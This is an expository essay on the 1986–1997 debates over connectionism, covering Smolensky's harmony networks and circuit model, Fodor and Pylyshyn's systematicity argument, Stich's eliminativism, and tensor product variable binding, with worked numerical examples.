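### Ohm's law as a limit

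Riley and Smolensky's *A Parallel Model of (Sequential) Problem Solving* describes a network that solves simple physics problems about one electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a certain resistance increases. Its answers are qualitative (each quantity goes up, goes down or stays the same).

The network has two sets of units. Feature units represent the changes in current, voltage and resistance. Each of the other units, which Smolensky called knowledge atoms, corresponds to a combination of changes that the laws of physics allow. Ohm's law, for example, states that voltage equals current times resistance. Each of these three quantities can rise, fall or stay the same, which gives 27 combinations, and the law permits 13 of them. If the current and the resistance both rise, the voltage must rise, but if the current rises and the resistance falls, the voltage can change in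 any of the three ways. Knowledge of Ohm's law is therefore spread over many atoms rather than stored as a single rule. The atoms support the features that fit them and receive support from those features.

Unlike the room network, this one includes randomness. In networks of this kind, a unit typically switches on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the harmony gained by switching it on and T is a number called the temperature. If d is 2, the probability is 0.55 at a temperature of 10 and 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5. The network starts at a high temperature so that it can leave a low peak of harmony and reach a higher one. The temperature then falls towards zero.

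While the network works on a question, its units change their values hundreds of times. At certain points, a group of units settles on part of the answer. Smolensky found that these parts came in essentially the same order as in a symbolic program that applies rules one after another. A theorist could therefore describe the network as reasoning step by step, although its units work in parallel.

Smolensky could also state when the laws of circuits describe the network's answers exactly. If a question has exactly one answer and the network has unlimited time, the network provably reaches that answer. The table compares this ideal case with the others.

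| Situation | What the circuit laws allow | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer, unlimited time | One answer | Reaches it |
| One correct answer, limited time | One answer | May miss it, more often as time gets shorter |
| Too little information | Several answers | Settles on one of them |
| Contradictory information | No answer | Satisfies as many of the laws as it can |

The network breaks Ohm's law only when it has to or when it runs out of time. A system of strict logical rules behaves differently when its premises contradict each other, because in standard logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

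No real run has unlimited time, so the circuit laws never describe the network's behavior with perfect reliability, although slower cooling can make errors arbitrarily rare. Newtonian mechanics similarly becomes exact only as speeds approach zero. As with the two-unit network, a theorist can say where the higher-level account holds and why. However, the circuit model's designers built the laws of circuits into the knowledge atoms instead of training the network. The proof shows that a network of soft constraints can obey strict rules in the limit, but it doesn't help an analyst find such rules in a trained network.

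### Following rules consciously

Smolensky made an exception for the conscious rule interpreter, which he thought a theorist could describe in terms of concepts "with reasonable precision". He still wanted to build it out of the same network as intuition. A network that can process language might store the sentence "if the light is red, stop" as an activation pattern. Connectionist memories can restore a whole pattern from part of it, so the sight of a red light would bring back the entire rule. The network's language abilities would then turn "stop" into action. Although the units all work at once, the memory retrieves one rule at a time and has to hold it steady while the network carries it out.

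With practice, ordinary learning adjusts the weights that lead directly from the red light to stopping. Eventually the network acts before it has time to retrieve the rule. Smolensky suggested that this is why experts are no longer aware of the rules they once followed. He supposed that people are conscious only of widespread activation patterns that last a relatively long time, and a practised response doesn't produce a lasting pattern.

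This exception is limited, because retrieving a rule and understanding its words are both intuitive processes, which by 8c have no tractable exact description in terms of concepts. The conceptual account works best after those two steps. Smolensky therefore described the rule interpreter as only approximately implemented in the network. The interpreter was also largely a plan in 1988, since he admitted that researchers could not yet make networks represent and interpret instructions in this way.

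### Units that still mean something

Smolensky's two examples are imperfect evidence for 8c because both use units that are conceptual by his own definition, which 8b rules out. Every unit in the room network stands for something people consciously think about, such as an oven or a bathtub. The circuit model's feature units represent changes in current and voltage, the terms in which a physics student would state the problem. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that they had treated "television" as if it were a basic feature, and that a more realistic model would represent it by a pattern over many units.

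This simplification matters because the room network's update rule is an exact law about furniture. Under that rule, an oven counts a set amount in favour of a refrigerator and a set amount against a bathtub. The network therefore has a complete, formal and precise description in terms of everyday concepts, and only the description in terms of kitchens and bathrooms is approximate. The example shows that laws about broad concepts can approximate laws about narrower ones, but not that exact laws lie below the level of concepts.

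John McCarthy (1987) thought the idea of a level between symbols and neurons was plausible enough to explore, but he pointed out in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* that the meanings of the units also limit what a network can represent. Each unit in the room network describes a property of a single room, so the network cannot represent relations between rooms, such as the fact that a butler's pantry lies between a kitchen and a dining room, or that a tiny windowless space opening only off a bedroom is a closet. He argued that adding such relations might require building an entirely different network and reusing nothing from the old one.

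In his general account, Smolensky did not claim that units are meaningless. He described them as standing for fine-grained features below the level of conscious concepts. Symbolic theories can use such features too, and linguists have long written rules for features of speech sounds that few speakers could name. In his reply to commentators, he treated the fineness of the meanings and the type of operation as independent, which gives four possibilities:

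| | Rules operating on symbols | Arithmetic on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday concepts | Traditional programs that model thought | Networks with one unit per concept |
| Finer features | Much of theoretical linguistics | Smolensky's distributed networks |

His article compares traditional programs with distributed networks and sets the linguistic theories aside. Those theories matter because rules about speech sounds could be exact and symbolic yet lie below the level of conscious concepts. Evidence that the exact account lies below that level would therefore not show that it is non-symbolic.

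The update rule holds whatever the units mean, even if they mean nothing, but their meanings help explain why the network succeeds. The past-tense model can treat a new verb like the verbs it resembles because its designers represented words by features of their sounds. With hidden units, researchers must first discover what features the units represent, and Smolensky conceded that there was no systematic way to do this. He told his commentators that the lower level of a complex network has clean processes but messy interpretations, while the upper level has the reverse.

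So 8c is best understood as a claim about the concepts people consciously use. It leaves open whether exact laws exist in a finer vocabulary, such as the features that interpretability researchers now look for in language models.

### Continuous equations and discrete steps

Hypothesis 8a requires a differential equation, yet the room network changed one unit at a time in separate steps, and many models of the period had units that were either on or off. Smolensky considered continuity fundamental and regarded such models as discrete simulations of continuous systems. Symbolic models have categories that an item either belongs to or doesn't, and rules that either apply or don't, so their designers need to add mechanisms to make them more flexible. A continuous system is flexible from the start, and sharp distinctions can emerge in higher-level descriptions of it.

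Smolensky's best historical evidence for continuity came from learning. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed networks of threshold units, but their methods worked only for the simplest networks that learn. Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams later replaced the threshold with a smooth curve, which allowed them to train more complex networks. This is evidence for continuous activations but not for continuous time. Today's layered networks have continuous activations but compute in discrete steps.

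Can a layered network that runs in discrete steps satisfy 8a? Consider the differential equation

da/dt = −a + f(Wa)

in which a is the list of activations and each unit moves towards the value that the update rule would give it. A computer can approximate the solution by advancing in steps of length h:

a(t + h) = a(t) + h[−a(t) + f(Wa(t))]

If h is 1, the two a(t) terms cancel and leave f(Wa(t)), which is the ordinary update rule. In this sense the ordinary network simulates a continuous one, but it may do so inaccurately. For example, suppose a single unit has a weight of −1.5 to itself and a function f that leaves its input unchanged. Starting from 1, the update rule gives −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375, and the values keep growing in magnitude. The differential equation becomes da/dt = −2.5a, whose solution shrinks smoothly to zero.

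Layered networks avoid this problem because activity flows in only one direction. If the input stays fixed, the first hidden layer in the continuous version settles at the value given by the update rule, then the next layer does the same, and so on up to the output. The continuous network comes to rest at exactly the activations that the layered network computes in a single pass. A layered network's results can therefore satisfy 8a, although the differential equation adds nothing to the layer-by-layer arithmetic that produces them. The same construction works for the blocks of a transformer. But when a language model writes text, it also chooses one token at a time and feeds it back in as input. Each choice is a jump between items in a fixed vocabulary, so the process as a whole isn't continuous.

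This difficulty does not undermine hypothesis 8c. The two-unit network ran in discrete steps, and its simple law for patterns still failed because the patterns overlapped and the function was non-linear. Both conditions are common in layered networks. Smolensky's account of schemas and categories is harder to apply to layered networks. He identified schemas and categories with peaks of harmony, which are resting states that nearby states move toward. The room network could settle into a kitchen or a bathroom because it had several such peaks. With its input fixed, a layered network has only one resting state, so any schemas in it must be something other than peaks.

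## 1988–1995: Implementation, elimination or approximation

Smolensky's article was published with responses from other researchers, who disagreed about what he had claimed. David Touretzky, who had built networks that carry out symbolic operations, read it as an argument for eliminating symbolic theories. Another commentator read it as a strong form of the view that networks implement symbolic programs. In his reply, Smolensky attributed both readings to the assumption that elimination and implementation are the only options. He called this the "Extremist Fallacy" and defended an intermediate position, on which symbolic theories are approximately true.

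### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the most influential case for implementation in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They had long defended the classical view that thinking operates on symbols that have parts, as sentences have words. They argued from what they called systematicity, the fact that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

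A classical architecture can explain why a system that can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Each thought is a complex symbol made of the symbols for John, loving and Mary, and the system can combine them in either order. Inference works similarly. A rule that takes "P and Q" and returns "P" applies to any two statements, so a system that can infer "it is raining" from "it is raining and it is cold" can also infer "it is windy" from "it is windy and it is dark".

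If a network has one unit for each complete thought, its designer could include a unit for "John loves Mary" and leave out the one for "Mary loves John". The designer could also connect "raining and cold" to "raining" without connecting "windy and dark" to "windy". The labels on these units have parts that the analyst can read, but the units have no parts that the network could use. Spreading each thought over many units doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a pattern that combines features of John, Mary and loving might not record who loves whom.

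This gives the connectionist two choices. A network without structured representations leaves systematicity unexplained, so it fails as a theory of thought. If the network does have such representations, and processes that respond to their structure, then it has a classical architecture and its units only implement it. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the usual arguments for connectionism make sense only if networks are meant as implementations of a classical architecture.

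They counted a level as cognitive if its states represent the world, and they accepted that Smolensky's units represent something, so they did not get this result by assigning units to a low level in advance. In their view, his theory merely "slice[s]" representations "thinner" than a theory of everyday concepts does. But a brain could be a connectionist network at the level of its neurons and still have representations with a classical architecture, so the argument has to depend on evidence about representations, such as systematicity.

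That evidence is less decisive than it looks, because a classical architecture allows systematicity without guaranteeing it. A programmer could write a grammar of thought in which "John" may appear only before a verb and "Mary" only after one. To explain why people aren't like this, a classical theorist has to assume that the grammar treats all names alike. This is a natural assumption, and connectionists in 1988 had nothing as simple to offer. Still, *Classical and Connectionist Models* (Corbí, 1993) pointed out that the argument is an inference to the best explanation, so it would fail if someone found a better one.

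The other weak point is the step from structured representations to a classical architecture. It assumes that if a network's representations have parts, they have them the way sentences do. Smolensky was already working on a different kind of structure, the tensor product representation, in which the parts of a thought are vectors added together.

### Why an implementation might matter

In their reply, *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford agreed that connectionism is a theory of implementation but denied that psychologists can therefore ignore it. A programmer can specify a program without mentioning the machine that will run it, but the machine still affects the program's speed and reliability and what happens when something breaks. Psychologists study all of these in people.

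Their clearest example was speed. Neurons are slow, so a mental process that takes less than a second can include only about 100 steps in a row. One correct way to add two numbers is to subtract 1 from the second and add 1 to the first until the second reaches zero. Adding a million to a million this way takes a million steps, yet most people can do the sum in under a second, so they must be using some other method. Fodor and Pylyshyn had replied that the limit rules out only the absurd idea that brains run programs the way electronic computers do, and that the firing of neurons might not be the relevant kind of step. Chater and Oaksford answered that even a limit 100 times higher would exclude many algorithms. A classical theorist can get around the limit by proposing that some steps run in parallel, but then has to say which ones, so the theory starts to depend on the hardware.

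Chater and Oaksford also disputed Fodor and Pylyshyn's account of damage. Fodor and Pylyshyn had pointed out that a classical machine can spread the contents of each memory register over many physical locations. Chater and Oaksford replied that it also matters whether items with similar meanings have similar codes. In a distributed representation, "peach" and "apricot" have similar patterns because they have similar meanings, so a damaged network that fails to recover "peach" is likely to produce "apricot". If the codes are arbitrary, there is no reason to expect the mistake to be close in meaning.

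Chater and Oaksford's most ambitious argument concerned everyday reasoning. If Fred walks past the window every morning at nine on his way to buy a newspaper, someone who sees him there will infer that he is about to buy one, but not if it is Christmas Day, he is being mugged, or he already has a paper. A rule for this inference would need a list of exceptions with no obvious end. Grouping the exceptions as "distracting situations" doesn't help much, because a road accident might distract Fred from buying a newspaper but not from going to work. Chater and Oaksford thought that networks could avoid the list, because their soft constraints supply a default and let other evidence override it.

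The difficulty for rules is real, but the solution was mostly a hope. A network generalises according to the similarity of its patterns, so it will get Fred right only if training has made the patterns for the right situations similar. Chater and Oaksford called such models "embryonic". They also moved away from their starting position, suggesting that it may be impossible to specify how people think without referring to the implementation. If that is so, networks don't implement a classical architecture in the way a computer implements a program.

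### A test for implementation

Smolensky used the strict sense. As he defined it, a lower-level account implements a higher-level one if, whenever a system follows the first exactly, it is guaranteed to have higher-level states that follow the second exactly. The higher-level account is then complete, formal and precise, the three qualities that hypothesis 8c denies to conceptual accounts of intuition. In symbols, the requirement is

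φ(F(x)) = G(φ(x))

where x is a state of the network, F is the network's update, φ reads off the meaning of a state, and G is the higher-level law. The left side lets the network run and then reads the meaning of the result. The right side reads the meaning first and then applies the law. The network implements the law if both sides agree for every state it can be in. (When one line of a program takes several machine instructions, F covers all of them together.)

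A suitable G exists only if states with the same meaning always lead to states with the same meaning. For example, in the two-unit network from 1986, each unit keeps 0.6 of its activation and receives 0.2 of the other's. If the "meaning" of a state is the sum of its two activations and there is no non-linear function, each activation contributes 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 of itself to the next sum, so G is "multiply by 0.8" and the equation holds for every state.

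If the network sets negative values to zero, the equation fails. The states (1, 1) and (4, −2) both sum to 2, but they become (0.8, 0.8) and (2, 0), which sum to 1.6 and 2.0. G would have to turn 2 into both 1.6 and 2.0, so no such law exists.

But if both activations are zero or more, the function changes nothing, and "multiply by 0.8" is exact. Every state after the first step meets this condition, so the network implements the law from then on, though not for all possible starting states.

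The equation is also too easy to satisfy. If φ returns the activations unchanged, G is simply F. If φ gives every state the same meaning, G only maps that meaning to itself. To show that a network implements a classical architecture, Fodor and Pylyshyn would need a φ that yields symbols with parts and a G that works on those parts. Even then, the equation covers only states that the network reaches by itself. Researchers later added tests in which they change the network's activations from outside.

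### Symbols and caloric

The philosopher Stephen Stich accepted much of Smolensky's account but drew a more radical conclusion. In *From connectionism to eliminativism* (1988), he argued for eliminativism about symbols: if exact laws of thought exist only at the level of units, then symbolic theories are false and mental symbols do not exist.

He took the history of theories of heat as his model. In the late eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier explained heat by caloric, an elastic fluid that flows from hot bodies into cold ones. The theory supported a serious research programme, and Sadi Carnot was still using it when he formulated an early version of the second law of thermodynamics. Later physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules, and their theory gave better predictions over a wider range of phenomena. Nothing in the new theory resembled an elastic fluid, so they concluded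 that caloric did not exist.

However, a false theory can be about real things. Ptolemy was badly wrong about how the planets move, but Copernicus did not show that Ptolemy's planets don't exist. Stich admitted that philosophers have no accepted test for deciding whether the things a false theory describes exist. He could only ask whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to the old entities, and he called the answer a "judgment call".

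Stich judged that networks contain nothing similar enough to symbols. A symbolic model adds a symbol for "not" to an existing structure when someone stops believing that a hippie touched a debutante and comes to believe the opposite. It adds a new symbol when someone learns what an echidna is. In both cases, a network changes weights throughout, and Stich expected no identifiable group of units to refer to echidnas.

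Smolensky thought the example supported his side, because thermodynamics survived the loss of caloric and molecular physics explained why its laws hold. This is a good answer about laws but a weaker one about entities, since Stich had claimed that symbols would disappear as caloric had. Smolensky partly agreed. He expected symbols to lose their status as hard, stable objects and become more abstract things that emerge from the activity of units, as he thought rigid bodies had in physics. The remaining disagreement is over whether something so changed should still be called a "symbol", and Stich had already said that no general rule settles such questions.

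### Sixteen sentences in one network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) extended the argument from symbols to beliefs in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They claimed that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, then people have no beliefs as common sense understands them. They took no position on whether memory does work that way.

They argued that common sense treats beliefs as separate states that have meanings and cause things. Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning train, but he also knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying, common sense assumes there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief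 about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

To show what would be missing in a network, Ramsey and colleagues trained one to classify sixteen sentences as true or false. Ten were true (such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills") and six were false (such as "Cats have gills"). The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They coded each sentence as sixteen ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property, and trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified two new sentences, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

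Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same sixteen sentences plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed throughout their weights, and the researchers could find no part of the second that stored the new sentence, whereas a symbolic memory would hold it as a separate, identifiable item. They also could find no common feature in the two networks' weights that corresponded to their shared belief that dogs have fur.

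The experiment shows less than this suggests. Leaving aside digits that never vary or that repeat their neighbours, the code for each of the sixteen sentences identifies the animal and uses three digits for the property. Scales, fins and gills each have one of these three digits on, while fur, paws, legs and fleas have two or three. All sixteen answers follow from the rule that a sentence about dogs or cats is true if at least two digits are on, and a sentence about fish is true if exactly one is. The network's answers to the two new sentences also fit this rule. The network may therefore have learned something like the rule instead of sixteen facts, in which case there is no reason to expect it to have sixteen separate parts.

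The code for "Fish have eggs" switches on two input units that are off for all the other sentences. One could therefore add the sentence to the first network by hand, changing only the four weights from one of these units to the hidden units so that each hidden unit receives the same total as it does for "Fish have scales". The network would then accept the new sentence, and its other sixteen answers would stay the same. Ramsey and colleagues instead trained the second network separately and found widespread differences between the two. But networks trained on identical sentences also usually differ throughout if they start from different random weights, so these differences are poor evidence that a network can't gain one belief at a time.

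They considered several ways a network might contain beliefs. One suggestion was that the belief that dogs have fur is the activation pattern that the sentence produces in the four hidden units. They replied that beliefs last, whereas a network has only one activation pattern at a time and loses it when the input changes. Most people, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it. Another suggestion was that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. They granted that the disposition lasts but denied that it is separate from the network's other dispositions, since the same weights produce them all. It would therefore make no sense to say that one disposition played a part in a particular inference while another did not.

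This last reply still holds even if a person can add sentences one by one, because it concerns Clouseau's question, not Henry's. But the sixteen-sentence network is a poor test of Clouseau's question. It classifies one sentence at a time and never infers a sentence from two others, so there is no inference in which one belief could be active and another idle. Corbí challenged the argument differently, by denying that common sense treats beliefs as so sharply separate. He thought common sense allows beliefs to depend moderately on one another while still being distinct enough to count.

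### Looking for beliefs in the weights

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden system for storing beliefs separately would seriously undermine their argument, though they thought it was up to their critics to find one. In 1995 Smolensky replied that one can recover a network's beliefs from its weights.

A network much smaller than theirs shows how this is possible. It has two input units, and its output is the weighted sum of their activations. Let the pattern (1, 1) stand for one sentence and (1, −1) for another, and let a higher output mean greater confidence that the sentence is true. If the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the output is 1 for the first sentence and 0.5 for the second. Both weights contribute to both answers, so neither weight belongs to either sentence. But the weights are also a sum of two patterns:

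(0.75, 0.25) = 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.25 × (1, −1)

The numbers 0.5 and 0.25 measure how strongly the network holds each sentence. Subtracting the first part leaves weights of 0.25 and −0.25. The output for the first sentence falls to 0, and the output for the second stays at 0.5. Like Henry, the network has forgotten only one thing, although every weight has changed.

In a 2000 article (abstract on PhilArchive), the philosopher Daniel Haybron distinguished distributed information, which is spread over many weights, from superposed information, where the same weights hold several pieces of information at once. He argued that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by particular stored items comes from superposition. A fact spread over a thousand weights would be easy enough to isolate if those weights stored nothing else.

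The small network superposes the two sentences, but one can still separate them because neither pattern is a multiple of the other. When a network stores more sentences than it has input units, they can no longer all be separated this way, because at least one code is a weighted sum of the others. Hidden units make separation harder still, because the output is no longer a weighted sum of the inputs. The sixteen-sentence network needs its hidden units, since no weighted sum of its inputs can follow the rule that suits both fish and dogs.

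A weaker result holds for networks with hidden units. If the network's layout and the codes for the sentences are fixed, the weight settings for which "Dogs have fur" gives an output above 0.9 form a definite region in the space of all possible settings. The networks that accept the sentence therefore have something in common that can be stated in terms of weights. But being in this region means little more than that a network outputs "true" when given the sentence. It doesn't show whether a belief played a part in some other judgment, and a network with a different layout or different codes would need its own region.

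### Refinement

Smolensky arranged the possible views in a spectrum according to how much truth they grant to laws at each level. Leaving out those who thought that only neuroscience could explain the mind, it looks like this:

| View | Laws about concepts | Laws about units |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Folklore | Exact |
| Refinement | Approximately correct | Exact |
| Revision | Exact, once networks have helped to correct them | Exact for the part of the mind that is a network |
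| Implementation | Exact | Exact, but irrelevant to the architecture of thought |

His own view was that the lower-level account refines the higher-level one, meaning that the higher-level laws are approximately true because of how the lower-level processes work. Under his Principle of Approximate Explanation, if the lower-level theory implies that, in certain circumstances, the higher-level laws hold to a certain degree of approximation, scientists may use the higher-level theory to explain what happens in those circumstances.

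The law "multiply the sum by 0.8" has this status in the two-unit network with the non-linear function. The starting states below all have a sum of 2, so the law predicts 1.6 for each.

| Starting activations | Predicted sum | Actual sum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| (3, −1) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| (3.5, −1.5) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| (4, −2) | 1.6 | 2.0 |

When the first activation is positive and the second is negative, the law is exact as long as the negative activation is at most a third the size of the positive one. Beyond that, the error grows steadily. Both the range where the law is exact and the error outside it follow from the update rule, as refinement requires.

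Touretzky had offered a more everyday example, a thermostat whose switch briefly bounces on and off when the temperature crosses the set point. He thought Smolensky would have to give up the rule "if it is too cold, the heating is on". Smolensky answered that he would write equations for the bouncing and derive the rule from them as an approximation. The equations should also give the rule's limits, such as how long the switch bounces and how quickly the temperature would have to fluctuate for the rule to fail altogether.

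In Smolensky's view, symbolic laws, like Newtonian mechanics, become exact only in a limit, and he listed several limits that matter for networks. One is the strength of connections. If a unit with the logistic function receives a total input of 0.2, its activation is 0.55. Multiplying its weights by 10 raises the activation to 0.88, and multiplying them by 50 raises it to 0.99995, so a weak preference becomes almost a rule. Other limits involve the number of units and the time the network has to settle or learn. The last is the overlap between stored patterns, which must approach zero to keep memories from interfering with one another.

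Reaching this last limit would remove the overlap that lets a network generalise from chimpanzees to gorillas. Real networks would have to fall short of the limit, so their symbolic laws would have exceptions.

Robert Van Gulick, another commentator, doubted that it matters so much where the exact laws are. The laws of gases are less exact than the laws for their molecules, but they may be more important, especially if they stay the same when details of the molecules change. Smolensky had more sympathy with this view than his emphasis on exactness suggests. He held that the approximate higher-level explanation is the only one anybody will have for most events within its range. When he called the account in terms of units complete, he meant only that its laws apply to everything the network does, whether or not anyone could use them to explain it all.

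He still thought that the level at which the exact laws hold should affect how researchers work. Take a symbolic program that models how people understand language. Someone who believes in implementation will keep the program's design, break it down into basic operations and build a network for each. Someone who believes in refinement will ask which aspects of human performance the program captures and which it misses, and will then look for a network that captures both, even if its design turns out to be quite different.

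Refinement also answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, at least in principle. A network could have representations with parts, and the parts could help explain its behaviour, without the laws about those parts being exact. Louise Antony and Joseph Levine objected that if symbolic structures explain what a network does, then the network implements them. Under the strict definition of implementation this doesn't follow, because a law can explain behaviour within its range without holding everywhere. But Smolensky had only shown that such a network was conceivable. To explain systematicity, he would also have to show that the approximation is good enough to make people's abilities as regular as they are.

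### Whether the match would be a miracle

The philosopher Jay Rosenberg raised a more basic doubt in 1990. He agreed with Smolensky about what refinement would require, but not that networks and symbolic models meet the requirement. Programmers design a symbolic model so that its steps follow the meanings of its symbols, whereas a network's patterns come from large numbers of units exchanging numbers. Rosenberg thought it would be something of a miracle if laws about such patterns matched the steps of the program even approximately, unless someone had built the network to implement the program. He favoured a division of labour between the two kinds of model, an approach Smolensky had dismissed as "blandly ecumenical".

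Smolensky's best example was open to this objection, since he and Riley had built the laws of electric circuits into their network by hand. The analogy with physics doesn't answer the objection either, because physicists had centuries of evidence that Newton's laws are nearly true of ordinary objects before they derived them from quantum theory. In 1990, nobody had comparable evidence that symbolic laws are nearly true of the processing inside trained networks.

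A network that learns from correct sums has to give answers that fit the rules of arithmetic, at least on its training examples, so this agreement requires neither luck nor deliberate design. But correct answers don't reveal the steps that produced them. One network might add column by column and carry, as a schoolchild does, while another might combine a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. Both would give correct sums, though only the first would match a program for column addition.

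## 1990–1997: Whether the parts of an activation pattern do causal work

Fodor and Pylyshyn had argued that a network with structured representations merely implements a classical architecture. To escape this conclusion, Smolensky needed patterns that have parts, but not in the way a sentence has words, and his first example was a pattern representing a cup of coffee.

### Coffee in a cup, a can and a tree

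In a symbolic program, the expressions "with(cup, coffee)" and "with(can, coffee)" contain the same symbol for coffee. To find the corresponding part in a network whose units stand for small perceptual features, Smolensky subtracted the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee. According to *Connectionist Languages of Thought* (Lormand, 1991), the remainder included features such as "hot liquid", "burnt odor" and "brown liquid contacting porcelain".

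This remainder represents coffee as it is found in a cup. Subtracting an empty can from a can of coffee would leave burnt-smelling granules in a cylinder, and subtracting a bare tree from a coffee tree would leave brown beans hanging in mid-air. Smolensky concluded that the network has a family of similar coffee patterns and no single symbol for coffee. In his view, the patterns have parts only approximately.

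Lormand, who defended the classical view, thought this dependence on context was an illusion. If one unit means "hot liquid" and another means "burnt odor", then the two together mean a hot liquid with a burnt odor in any context. The remainder is therefore a list of features with fixed meanings. The network would need something more to represent the liquid, the granules and the beans as the same stuff, and that might well be an ordinary symbol for coffee.

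Lormand seems right about the example as it stands. The coffee features also have their own units, so the part is physically present in the whole, much as a word is in a sentence. A second weakness is that a sum of features doesn't record who loves whom, and this matters more for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, solved this second problem. He treated a structure as a set of roles, each with something that fills it. In "Jack loves Jill", Jack fills the role of subject and Jill the role of object. Every filler has a vector f, and every role has a vector r. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies each number in f by each number in r:

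(f ⊗ r)ᵢⱼ = fᵢ rⱼ

The result is the tensor product of the two vectors. If f has n numbers and r has m, the product occupies n × m units, one for each pair. The tensor product representation of a whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

S = Σ f ⊗ r

Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, explains the method with "Jack loves Jill". Four units are enough if we leave out the verb. Let Jack be (1, 1), Jill (1, −1), the subject role (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1). A role and a filler can share a vector without confusion, because they enter the product in different places. The bindings, written as two rows of two units, are:

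- Jack as subject: [[1, 1], [1, 1]]
- Jill as object: [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]
- the sum, "Jack loves Jill": [[2, 0], [0, 2]]

The same procedure gives [[2, 0], [0, −2]] for "Jill loves Jack", so the pattern records who loves whom.

Multiplying each row by half the subject vector, (0.5, 0.5), and adding up the products in that row recovers the subject. For "Jack loves Jill", the top row gives 1 + 0 and the bottom row gives 0 + 1, so the result is (1, 1), the vector for Jack. The same calculation with half the object vector, (0.5, −0.5), gives (1, −1), the vector for Jill.

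Smolensky proved that exact recovery is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If they are independent but not at right angles, recovery requires other vectors in place of the halved roles. Two role units allow at most two independent roles. Suppose a third role, for the place where something happens, has the vector (1, 0), which lies halfway between subject and object. Reading the subject of "Jack loves Jill in Paris" in the same way as before now gives Jack plus half of Paris. In general, the filler of role j leaks into the reading of role i with a strength of

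(rⱼ · rᵢ) / (rᵢ · rᵢ)

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Here the strength is 1/2. A larger network has room for more roles with little overlap, and its accuracy falls gradually as the structures grow. A computer memory with a fixed number of slots is exact until it is full and then has to leave something out.

Storing several sentences at once causes a different confusion. If the network adds "Jack loves Jill" to "Bill loves Mary", it gets the same result as adding "Jack loves Mary" to "Bill loves Jill", because both sums contain the same two subjects and the same two objects. Smolensky found this problem in strings of letters and showed that choosing different roles can prevent it. For example, a network could bind Jack to the role "lover of Jill" instead of "subject".

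Many earlier networks are special cases of the tensor product. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce English, had a separate pool of units for each of seven letter positions. Each position is thus a role with its own single role unit, which keeps the parts physically separate. With distributed roles, every unit can belong to every binding. In "Jack loves Jill", two of the four units have an activation of zero because Jack's binding contributes 1 to each and Jill's contributes −1.

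With these particular roles, the left column of the pattern is the subject plus the object, and the right column is the subject minus the object. This is much like storing the numbers 7 and 3 as their sum, 10, and their difference, 4. Neither 7 nor 3 is written down, but both can be recovered.

### Parts with no place of their own

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (first published in 1990), denied that such patterns have parts that can cause anything. By their definition, one expression is a classical constituent of another only if the first is physically present whenever the second is. For example, anyone who writes "Jack loves Jill" also writes "Jack". But a network in the state [[2, 0], [0, 2]] contains neither Jack's vector nor Jack's binding. According to Hadley's (1996) summary of their argument in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic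 Necessity*, parts that are not physically present cannot cause anything, so no mental process can be sensitive to them.

Smolensky had himself described the parts of his patterns as in a sense imaginary. In a long reply published in 1995, he argued that these constituents explain why a tensor product network's results make sense, although the network's algorithm operates on the activations of units. In a symbolic program, the algorithm manipulates the constituents themselves, which also explain the program's behaviour. He had already taken this view in the 1990 article, which described symbolic operations, such as removing the first item from a list, as "mathematical relations between patterns of activity" and not as steps that the network carries out in sequence.

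In the four-unit example, a network can turn "Jack loves Jill" into "Jill loves Jack" by reversing the signs of the two units in the right column and leaving the others alone. The same operation swaps subject and object for any two fillers, because the right column is always the subject minus the object. The network never produces the vector for Jack or Jill, but to explain why changing the signs swaps subject and object, one has to describe the pattern as a sum of bindings.

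In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) said that the proposal's vectors "encode Classical trees" (branching diagrams that show how a sentence is put together), but he denied that the proposal solved the problem of systematicity.

Hadley thought Smolensky had conceded too much. He argued that a network builds the complex pattern out of vectors for Jack and Jill. Those vectors cause the pattern to have mathematical regularities, which in turn cause the network's later behaviour, so the constituents are causes. This argument works for a pattern that a network has just assembled. But it shows only that Jack's vector helped produce the pattern, and Fodor and McLaughlin were asking what the pattern contains now.

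The pattern itself provides a better answer. Another unit could add half the activation of each unit in the bottom row. It would get 1 from "Jack loves Jill" and "Jack loves Jack", but −1 from "Jill loves Jack" and "Jill loves Jill", so its response would depend only on the subject. An experimenter could also change only the subject of "Jack loves Jill". Subtracting 2 from both units in the bottom row gives [[2, 0], [−2, 0]], which is the pattern for "Jill loves Jill".

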